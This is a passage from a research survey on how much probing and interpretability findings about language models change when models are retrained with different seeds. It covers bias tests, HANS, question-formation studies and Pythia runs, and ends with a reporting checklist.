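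The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't show that the noise between runs and the noise within a run are equally large. A probing study could measure the ratio of the first to the second at a size where it has several runs, such as 410M. It could then multiply the fluctuation within its single run of a larger model by that ratio to estimate the noise between runs at that size. The estimate is rough and can't replace a test, because it assumes that the ratio stays the same as models grow.

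Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's *signal* as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well how often a ranking of training corpora based on small models would hold at 1B parameters ($R^2$ = 0.63). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints made these rankings slightly more reliable. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, the 60M and 1B models agreed on 71.3% of pairs, up from 68.9%. The gain is small partly because averaging removes only the fluctuation within a run and does not correct for a lucky or unlucky seed.

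Changing the measure helped more. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the number of bits the model needs to predict the correct answer, the ratio for the 30-benchmark average rose from 10.0 to 31.5. Codelength is the obvious equivalent for probes, and it might separate model sizes more clearly than accuracy does. Researchers could test this on the PolyPythias by dividing the gap in probe results between model sizes by the standard deviation across seeds for each measure.

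## Published conclusions that changed when models were retrained

Retraining language models has reversed or weakened several kinds of conclusions about them, most clearly in tests that do not train a probe. These tests compare activation vectors directly, compare the probabilities of sentences, or score a model's answers after fine-tuning. The type of test matters because a probe, unlike a fixed formula, learns new weights for each model and so can adapt to it.

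### Association tests that change sign

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five BERT-Base models and five BERT-Large models. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They ran three published tests of social bias on all ten models. They call these tests probes, though none involves training a classifier.

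One of the three, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), measures whether a model's vectors for one group of concepts lie closer to a given attribute than its vectors for another group do. For example, it can compare mental illnesses ($X$) and physical illnesses ($Y$) with words for "temporary" ($A$) and "permanent" ($B$), all placed in sentences with little other content. For each vector $w$ in $X$ or $Y$, the test calculates

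$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then the effect size

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means that mental illness is more closely associated with "temporary" than physical illness is. If $s$ averages 0.02 for mental illnesses and 0 for physical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then $d$ is 0.5. Lowering the average for mental illnesses by 0.04 would change $d$ to −0.5. A permutation test gives the p-value.

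On some of the tests that Aribandi and colleagues ran, the effect size was positive in one run and negative in another. Some results were significant at the 1% level in only some runs. A study of one run could therefore report an association, and a study of another could report the opposite. The results also changed within a single model when Aribandi and colleagues used the vectors for the target words instead of a vector for the whole sentence.

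The angles between a model's vectors must differ from run to run to produce these reversals. The arbitrary orientation of each model's activations can't explain them, because rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that pretraining does little to constrain these angles, since the loss only requires the model to compute the right word probabilities from its vectors.

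They also clustered the sentence vectors without labels to see whether, for instance, pleasant and unpleasant sentences would separate. Whether they did varied between runs and between checkpoints of the same run. A trained probe might still have separated the sentences every time. Suppose two pleasant sentences have the vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two unpleasant ones have (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Clustering splits them by the large first number, which is unrelated to pleasantness, but a linear probe can use the second number to classify all four correctly. An unstable SEAT result is therefore weak evidence that a probe score would also be unstable.

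### Stereotype scores

The other two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use the model's output probabilities. Each item compares a stereotype with an anti-stereotype. The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype the higher probability, so a neutral model would score 50.

Aribandi and colleagues expected CrowS-Pairs scores to vary more between runs because the benchmark has about a third as many items, spread over more categories, and its scoring multiplies together the probabilities of nearly all the words in a sentence. The scores did vary more across the five BERT-Base runs. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation to expect if the runs differed only by chance, independently on each item. It is calculated from the published averages as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the average score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of items.

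| Test and category | Items | Average score | Standard deviation over runs | Most that independent answers would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 57.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 516 | 54.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 262 | 58.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 68.9 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| StereoSet, all | 4,226 | 57.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| StereoSet, race | 1,938 | 54.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
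| StereoSet, religion | 156 | 51.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Religion has the widest spread. On CrowS-Pairs, a run two standard deviations below the average would score 53, which is nearly neutral, and a run two standard deviations above it would score 85. The average for religion is also lower on StereoSet, where it is close to 50. On many items, three of the five runs scored one sentence higher and two scored the other higher.

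Scores on ordinary tasks varied little across the BERT-Base models, and nobody could have predicted from them which models would look biased. After fine-tuning, the models averaged 91.2% on sentiment classification (SST-2), with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 92.1% on a question-answering task (QNLI), with a standard deviation of 0.2. On RTE, a much smaller test, they averaged 71.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

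Aribandi and colleagues recommend that users of such tests limit their conclusions to the checkpoint they tested. But a modest preference for stereotypes seems typical of the recipe, since the average overall score of the five BERT-Base runs is at least 2.5 standard deviations above 50 on both tests. The scores for individual categories are much less reliable.

### Unstable models or unreliable benchmarks

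The models may instead be equally biased, and the benchmarks may measure the bias badly. Van der Wal and colleagues followed three gender measures, including the gender items from CrowS-Pairs, through the training of the PolyPythias and found large variance between seeds. They suspect this variance comes from problems such as small benchmarks and poor test items, but they didn't test this explanation.

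In a rough check using Aribandi and colleagues' figures, chance differences on individual items are enough to explain the spread in every StereoSet category for both sizes of BERT. The same is true of the gender items in CrowS-Pairs, which fits van der Wal and colleagues' suspicion.

It is not true of CrowS-Pairs as a whole, or of its race items. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but if the true value for race were 2.2, an estimate of 4.7 or more would occur only about once in a thousand times. The runs must therefore differ in a way that affects many items at once. One likely reason is that many items mention the same few groups, so a run with unusual associations for one group will answer the items about that group similarly. That would be a real difference between the models, although a benchmark with more groups and more varied sentences might show that it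 is narrower than "racial bias".

Whichever explanation is right, a category score from one model is poor evidence about the training recipe. More and better benchmark items will help if the benchmark is the problem, but only more pretraining runs will help if the models really differ.

### The HANS challenge set

HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models trained to judge if one sentence follows from another rely on shortcuts. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Such a model scores 0% on pairs like this, while guessing gives 50%.

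In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the released BERT-Base model 100 times on MNLI. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the fine-tuning examples. On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of them on average.

On HANS, most of the variation came from pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it:

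| Construction in the first sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Depending on the run, a researcher with one fine-tuned model could have concluded that BERT is completely insensitive to word order or that it usually detects when the subject and object are swapped. Scores on prepositional phrases had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs, so if they are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten runs scored above chance.

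Other conclusions hold for all 100 runs. Every run failed on passives and did well on the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, averaging at least 93% in each broad category. Accuracy across all five constructions averaged 28%, so the finding that BERT tends to rely on word overlap after training on MNLI still holds, though how much it does so varies from run to run.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues sorted the same 100 models by their performance on the word-overlap pairs. The models that generalized and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with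 higher loss between them. The difference in accuracy therefore reflects different solutions and not just luck on borderline examples.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 models all share one pretraining run, so they can't show the effect of the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating pretraining too would increase the variation. Sellam and colleagues later fine-tuned each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times on MNLI. Accuracy on all the HANS pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

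This range doesn't show that the guess was right. It covers three categories of pairs, while the wide ranges in the table come from only one of them. Accuracy in the 100 earlier models ranged from 5% to 55% in the first category, 1% to 14% in the second and 3% to 24% in the third. If the categories are equally large, the overall accuracy of those models varied by at most 28 points, even though they shared a single pretraining run. The higher agreement between MultiBERTs that share a pretraining seed is better evidence that pretraining has an effect.

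Because HANS tests fine-tuned models, a probe on the original activations might still find information about subjects and objects in every run.

### A grammatical preference that failed on a second task

Training with more seeds cannot fix a conclusion that rests on a single task. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) studied how networks learn to form English questions. To turn "the dogs that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "will the dogs that can swim bark?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the ungrammatical "can the dogs that swim will bark?" The training examples fitted both rules, so a network's output on new sentences showed which rule it tended to learn.

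McCoy and colleagues tested six kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained 100 networks of each kind on each of two small artificial versions of English, or 1,200 in all. Only one kind, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, strongly preferred the correct rule for forming questions. Attention lets the part of the network that writes the question look back at earlier stages of reading. The researchers suggested that a learner might acquire this preference from the language and the general workings of the network, without a built-in constraint to use grammatical structure.

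This claim was based on more than one seed, and the 2018 paper already warned about seeds. Most of the long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, another type of recurrent network) with attention learned the wrong rule, but one was almost perfect. A researcher who trained only that one would have reached the opposite conclusion about LSTMs.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) repeated the question task and added a second one, changing past-tense sentences to the present. "The cat by the dogs slept" should become "the cat by the dogs sleeps", because the verb agrees with the subject. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "sleep". The training examples again fitted both rules. The figures are medians over 100 networks of each kind.

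| Network | Correct auxiliary in questions | Correct verb in present tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by content | 17% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM, attention by position | 5% | 0% |
| Tree-structured network, given the correct parse | 99% | 94% |

When retrained with 100 new seeds, the GRU still preferred the structural rule in the question task, at least with the 2018 form of attention, which selects words by their position. On the new task, the same kind of network learned the wrong rule almost every time, so its preference in questions did not come from a general tendency to follow grammatical structure. Only the tree-structured network learned the structural rule in both tasks, and the 2020 paper concludes that a human-like preference probably requires structure in the network itself.

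Results still varied widely between seeds in some cases. For simple recurrent networks with content-based attention, accuracy on questions ranged from 17% to 90%. Although the median of 64% is a fair summary of the group, it would be a poor prediction of another such network's accuracy.

The later conclusion is also limited. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most six-layer transformers reached 100% on a similar question task without any tree structure. This shows that some other networks can learn the rule for questions, but showing a general preference would take a second task.

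### The original BERT on question answering

All 25 MultiBERTs score higher than the released BERT model, a common baseline, on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, but the gap depends on the length of training. Sellam and colleagues found that their reproductions matched the original after one million steps, the length of the original training run, and clearly exceeded it after two million. The original's lower score may therefore reflect shorter training rather than an unlucky seed.

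The original's low score therefore looks more like a result of shorter training than of a bad seed. But training length doesn't explain everything. On GLUE, a collection of other language tasks, the reproductions scored lower than the original at one million steps and caught up only at two million. Sellam and colleagues couldn't match the original on all tasks with a single set of training settings. The corpus version, the sequence length and the seed remain possible causes of the original's unusual combination of scores.

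When interpreting a published comparison, which baseline it used matters more than why the baselines differ. An average MultiBERT beats the original BERT on SQuAD by about two points, so a new model that beats the original by two points may be no better than an average MultiBERT.

### A Pythia run that never learned the task

A model can also lack the ability that researchers want to explain. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used indirect object identification, a popular test case in interpretability research. Given the text "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The study compared Pythia models with a simple algorithm that finds the repeated name and outputs the other one.

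To test whether a model follows the algorithm, the study looks for a part of the model's activations that holds the result of this check. It copies that part from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another, and observes whether the answer changes as it would if the model followed the algorithm. A trained map transforms the activations to make this part easier to find. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted even models that couldn't do the task, including untrained ones. The paper concludes that, without limits on the map, a good fit is little evidence that a model follows the algorithm.

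The standard Pythia-410M model learns to identify indirect objects, starting at about step 3,000. When the study tested seeds 1 to 5 from the PolyPythias, one had still not learned the task by the end of training. The conclusion that Pythia-410M can identify indirect objects therefore holds for five of the six runs. The five new seeds include the two outlier runs with loss spikes, so the failure may come from a run that went wrong rather than from normal variation.

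For another seed, the researchers found no map that made the algorithm fit. They suspect the map was poorly trained, since they had too little computing power to try many settings. In probing, too, a low score on one seed can mean that the probe trained badly, and retraining it takes much less work than trying to explain a difference between models that doesn't exist.

Neither exception changed the paper's main conclusion, but researchers studying how Pythia-410M identifies indirect objects would have had nothing to explain if they had used only the failed seed.

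### Findings from trained probes

The closest case to a reversal with a trained probe comes from Sellam and colleagues, who trained a coreference classifier on frozen BERT activations. The classifier's gender bias varied so much between the MultiBERTs that a claim such as "BERT's representations lead to strong gender bias" could be right or wrong depending on the seed.

Other results from trained classifiers held up, including the effect of extra training with swapped pronouns and the timing of the PolyPythias' probe curves.

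The 2018 study of question formation also trained probes, and its results show how a probing explanation can fail even when it covers many seeds. For each network, McCoy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the vector that represents the whole sentence once the network has read it, to predict the main auxiliary, the fourth word and the subject noun. The fourth word depends only on position, and the main auxiliary depends on grammatical structure. The subject noun was always the second word in these simple sentences, so a network could find it by position or by structure.

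The GRU with attention encoded the main auxiliary well but the other two words poorly. The LSTMs and the GRU without attention encoded all three well, yet usually produced questions with the wrong auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggested that the GRU with attention succeeded because it ignored information about position rather than because it encoded grammar better.

The 2020 results weaken this explanation as a general account, since the same kind of network relied on the nearest noun in the tense task. The explanation may still be right for questions. Testing it would require probing the networks trained on the second task to see whether they encode position, which the others did not.

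This evidence doesn't show how often published probing results fail when someone retrains the model. The bias tests and HANS are a poor guide to that rate because they measure things other than probe accuracy.

### Which conclusions reversed, weakened or held

"Reversed" in the table means new runs or a new task supported the opposite conclusion. "Weakened" means the conclusion held in only some runs, or the size of the effect depended heavily on the run.

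| Conclusion | How researchers measured it | New evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT associates one group of concepts with a given attribute (SEAT) | Cosines between vectors, no trained probe | Ten pretraining runs, five at each of two sizes | Reversed on some tests |
| BERT has strong religious stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | Output probabilities | Five BERT-Base runs | Weakened |
| BERT slightly prefers stereotypes overall | Output probabilities | Five BERT-Base runs | Held |
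| BERT relies on word overlap after training on MNLI (HANS) | Answers after fine-tuning | 100 fine-tuning runs, then 25 pretraining runs | Held on average and for passives, weakened for other constructions |
| GRUs with attention prefer the correct rule for questions | Answers of the trained network | 100 new runs | Held for attention by position |
| Such networks can acquire a general preference for grammatical structure | Answers of the trained network | A second task | Reversed, by the task and not by the seeds |
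| The original BERT's SQuAD score is typical | Answers after fine-tuning | 25 pretraining runs | Weakened, probably in part because of training length |
| Pythia-410M learns to identify indirect objects | Model output | Five more pretraining runs | Weakened, with one failure |
| Flexible maps can fit an algorithm to almost any network | Trained map on frozen activations | Five more pretraining runs | Held in most runs |
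| BERT's activations lead to a certain level of gender bias | Trained classifier on frozen activations | 25 pretraining runs | Weakened |
| Training with swapped pronouns reduces that bias | Trained classifier on frozen activations | 25 paired runs | Held |
| Linguistic information appears early in training | Trained linear probes | Ten runs at each of five sizes | Held |

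## Reporting results, and what a single trained model can support

Most language models that people use come from a single pretraining run, and outside researchers can't repeat the run with another seed. Probing such a model is still worthwhile because many useful claims are only about that model.

### Claims that one run can support

Suppose a company trains a probe on its deployed model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It needs to know whether the probe works on this model and on the requests users will send. Testing this requires realistic held-out requests, including attempts to evade the probe, and a second pretraining run would not help.

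| Claim | Is one run enough? | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| This probe detects harmful requests in this model | Yes | Realistic test data |
| Changing activations along this direction changes this model's answers | Yes | An experiment that changes them |
| In this model, layer 16 encodes X more clearly than layer 8 | Yes | Enough test sentences, and a check of probe noise |
| Pretraining of this kind *can* produce a model that encodes X | Yes | Controls for what the probe could learn by itself |
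| Models trained this way encode X | No | Several runs of the recipe |
| Larger models encode X more clearly | No | Several runs at each size |

Claims about one model apply only to its current weights. Aribandi and colleagues warn about practitioners who analyse a model thoroughly, retrain it and assume the findings still hold. If the company in the example retrained its model, it would have to retest its probe and would probably need a new one, since directions rarely match between seeds.

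One run can also disprove a claim about all runs. The Pythia-410M run that never learned to identify indirect objects is enough to show that the recipe doesn't guarantee this ability.

One run can't show how common a property is across runs. Suppose that each run either encodes a property or doesn't, and that all $n$ runs in a study do. At 95% confidence, the lowest proportion $p$ of runs encoding the property that is compatible with this result satisfies $p^n=0.05$. It is 5% for one run, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 89% for 25. A second BERT would almost certainly encode parts of speech too, but we expect this because of evidence other than the first BERT.

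*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports an extreme example from vision models, which it sorts by whether decoding their image patches gives an aligned explanation, an inverted one or none. In one training configuration, three seeds produced one model of each kind, so a study of a single run could have attributed any of the three outcomes to the configuration. The training data made some outcomes more likely than others, but detecting such a tendency takes several runs.

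### Substitutes for retraining

Researchers who can't repeat the pretraining have four common alternatives, each of which covers a different source of variation.

| Substitute | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| More probe seeds on the same model | The probe's initial weights and data shuffling | All variation from pretraining |
| Retraining only the last part | Data order late in training | Initial weights and early training |
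| Models from several developers | Seed, corpus, architecture and recipe, all mixed together | The separate effect of each |
| A small multi-seed suite | Initial weights and data order in small models | Whether large models vary in the same way |

More probe seeds can expose an unreliable measurement. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) similarly repeated a control that disabled randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia-1B. With the original random choice, the score rose from 4% in the intact model to 36%. Eight new choices gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%, so the original score was the highest of the nine. In OLMo-1B, the original choice was typical. This kind of check takes little compute and is always worth doing, but all nine Pythia-1B results come from a single trained model.

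**Retraining the last part** underestimates the variation between full runs. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this with small character-level models. They took a partly trained model, made copies, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. They then compared the copies' disagreement in predicting text with that of fully independent runs. If the copies share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the share of the disagreement that is lost is roughly

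$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement. Splitting 90% of the way through would lose about 82%, but this is extrapolated from splits no later than 62.5%. The disagreement measure behaves like a variance, so if probe scores followed the same law, models that split halfway would have a standard deviation about 40% too small. Splitting after the first 10% would preserve more of the variation but save hardly any compute.

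Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using the formula in reverse, to estimate the disagreement between full runs from late splits, which take less compute. Researchers could try this in a probing study, but they would first have to check the formula on probe scores in a model with several full runs.

Fine-tuning has the same limitation. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares ways of training a known behaviour into a model so that researchers can test interpretability tools on it. Repeating this training on reshuffled data hardly changed the interpretability scores, but replacing the OLMo base model with a Gemma model sometimes changed which training method produced the most interpretable models. The two base models differ in much more than their seed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining randomness. But it means stable results from repeated fine-tuning may hold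 for only one base model.

Testing models from several developers is a good way to check whether a property is widespread. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained sentiment probes on 11 models from five families, with 1B to 72B parameters. The probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These models come from separate training runs, so a single lucky seed can't explain the result.

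The differences between the models are much harder to interpret. The probe scored 92% on Llama-3.2-1B but only 67% on the slightly larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. The seed could explain the gap, but so could the corpus, the architecture or the decision to probe every model at three quarters of its depth.

Studies of this kind can also look more precise than they are. Armstrong and colleagues moved probes between models in all 110 possible source-and-target pairs, but those pairs involve only 11 models. When they resampled models instead of pairs, their confidence intervals became two to three times wider. The effective sample size may be even smaller than 11, since models from the same family often share data and training methods.

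### From small models to large ones

Testing a result on a multi-seed suite of small models is the only one of these substitutes that isolates the pretraining seed, but it works only if large models behave like small ones. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from their probes that stability in smaller models is "strongly indicative" of stability in larger ones, but their largest model has 410M parameters.

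Even within that range, results from the smaller models did not predict the outliers at 410M. Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, but none of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was. If outliers were equally likely at every size, the chance that both would be 410M models is about 4%. Someone who had trained models only up to 160M would have concluded that this recipe almost never fails.

*Start Making Sense(s)* found that the timing of a change carried over from small to large models better than the mechanism behind it. In both the 14M and the 410M model, the ability to distinguish the meanings of words like "lamb" changed sharply early in training. Rivière and Trott then tested whether the attention heads involved still attended to the word that determines the meaning when it was further away, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14M model, one of the two main heads attended to "of"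 instead of "friendly". Several heads in the 410M model still attended to the right word, and some also did so when that word was a verb.

Disabling the chosen heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in the 14M model as in the 410M model. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and they probably overlap more. Even if a study of the 14M seeds alone had shown that the mechanism repeats across seeds, its conclusions could therefore have been wrong for the 410M model.

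Seed variation also decreases slowly as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models falls in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between 0.08 and 0.20. At Pythia's value of 0.138, a model 100 times larger would have about 53% of the disagreement. Since this measure behaves like a variance, the typical difference between two runs would still be about 73% as large. The decline was slower for hard-to-predict tokens. Probe scores may follow another pattern, but there is little reason to assume that seed variation disappears in large models.

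Researchers can now check this more directly with Delphi, a suite of open models with up to 25B parameters, some of them trained from several seeds (Marin Community, model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*). According to *Meta Models* (2026), Delphi has three seeds at each of its second- and third-largest compute budgets, but only one run at the largest. The seed comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues include Delphi models of up to 9.7B parameters.

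A sensible plan is to measure seed variation with ten PolyPythias per size and then repeat the probe on the three largest Delphi models that share a recipe. Three runs can be enough to find that a supposedly general result fails in larger models, but they estimate a standard deviation with a relative error of about 50%, which is too imprecise to measure precisely how much the variation has changed. The Delphi models differ from the PolyPythias in architecture and corpus, so a failure wouldn't necessarily be due to size.

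### When no other seeds are available

Most models have no public runs from other seeds, so one could object that generalization is too difficult to study. Trott accepts that these runs are scarce and adds that the available models are also not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers choose which models to train for their own scientific or commercial reasons.

Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to answer, and that researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2. A study also doesn't have to test every kind of correspondence between models. Comparing the layers where a property appears, for instance, takes several finished models but no intermediate checkpoints. These are good reasons to use the existing suites, but someone studying a particular 70B model with one run still has to make a narrower claim.

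Another objection is that automated tools will make generalization unnecessary, because researchers can examine each new model. Trott answers that they would still need a theory of how models resemble each other and differ. The objection has some force for probing, because training a probe takes little compute. Someone responsible for ten deployed models should probe all ten rather than generalize from one. But a developer choosing between two training recipes needs to predict what models will encode before training them.

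Aribandi and colleagues advise users to limit their conclusions to one checkpoint, and they recommend that researchers who propose a new test try it on a range of models and probe settings. This division of work seems fair because one thorough reliability study can serve everyone who later uses the test.

### A reporting checklist

In the following invented study, researchers test whether a probe identifies the types of named entities more easily from layer 16 of Pythia-410M than from layer 8. They chose both layers in advance. Each score is a macro-F1 averaged over three probes.

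| Pretraining seed | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2 | 63.0 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 62.8 | +2.4 |
| 2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 60.8 | 62.8 | +2.0 |
| 6 | 61.5 | 62.1 | +0.6 |
| 7 | 60.9 | 62.4 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 60.1 | 62.8 | +2.7 |
| 9 | 61.0 | 62.9 | +1.9 |
| 3 (excluded) | 55.7 | 54.5 | −1.2 |
| 4 (excluded) | 54.9 | 52.6 | −2.3 |

The average difference over the eight included runs is 1.75 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.3. With all ten runs, it is 1.05 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.2. Layer 16 is therefore better in runs that trained normally, but the evidence is inconclusive for all runs the recipe produces. If the paper had reported only the eight runs, readers could not have known that the result depends on excluding the other two.

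| Item | Entry for this study | How a reviewer should read a paper that omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Ten pretraining runs | Assume there was one, and read "models" as "this model" |
| Probes per run | Three per layer, averaged within each run | Some of the difference between runs may be probe noise |
| What the seed varied | Initial weights and batch composition | "Seeds" may mean probe seeds or data splits, in which case the error bars don't cover retraining |
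| Per-run scores | The table above | The average may hide two groups of runs, or an effect that comes from one run |
| Excluded runs | Seeds 3 and 4, for loss spikes, by a rule fixed before probing | The researchers may have dropped runs that disagreed, so ask how many they started with |
| Test used | Paired t-test with one difference per run | The p-value may treat probes, sentences or checkpoints as independent runs |
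| Scope of the claim | Pythia-410M runs without loss spikes, on this test set | Accept only the narrowest claim that the other entries support |

The most misleading omission is probably not saying what the seed varied, because readers may take "five seeds" to mean five trained models. Armstrong and colleagues state that each of their five seeds redraws the prompts, the data for moving probes between models and the random controls. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* states that its additional seeds change the initial weights and the data order, and gives the score and paired difference for each seed. An average would have hidden the change of sign in the effect on grammar. Michaelov and colleagues name the seed they excluded at both GPT-2 sizes and explain why.

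The same checklist works for a study of one large model. For a probe of Pythia-12B, the entries might be one pretraining run, five probe seeds, no excluded runs, and a bootstrap over test sentences. The scope would be the released 12B model, and the paper should state that its error bars include variation from the choice of test sentences but not from retraining the model.
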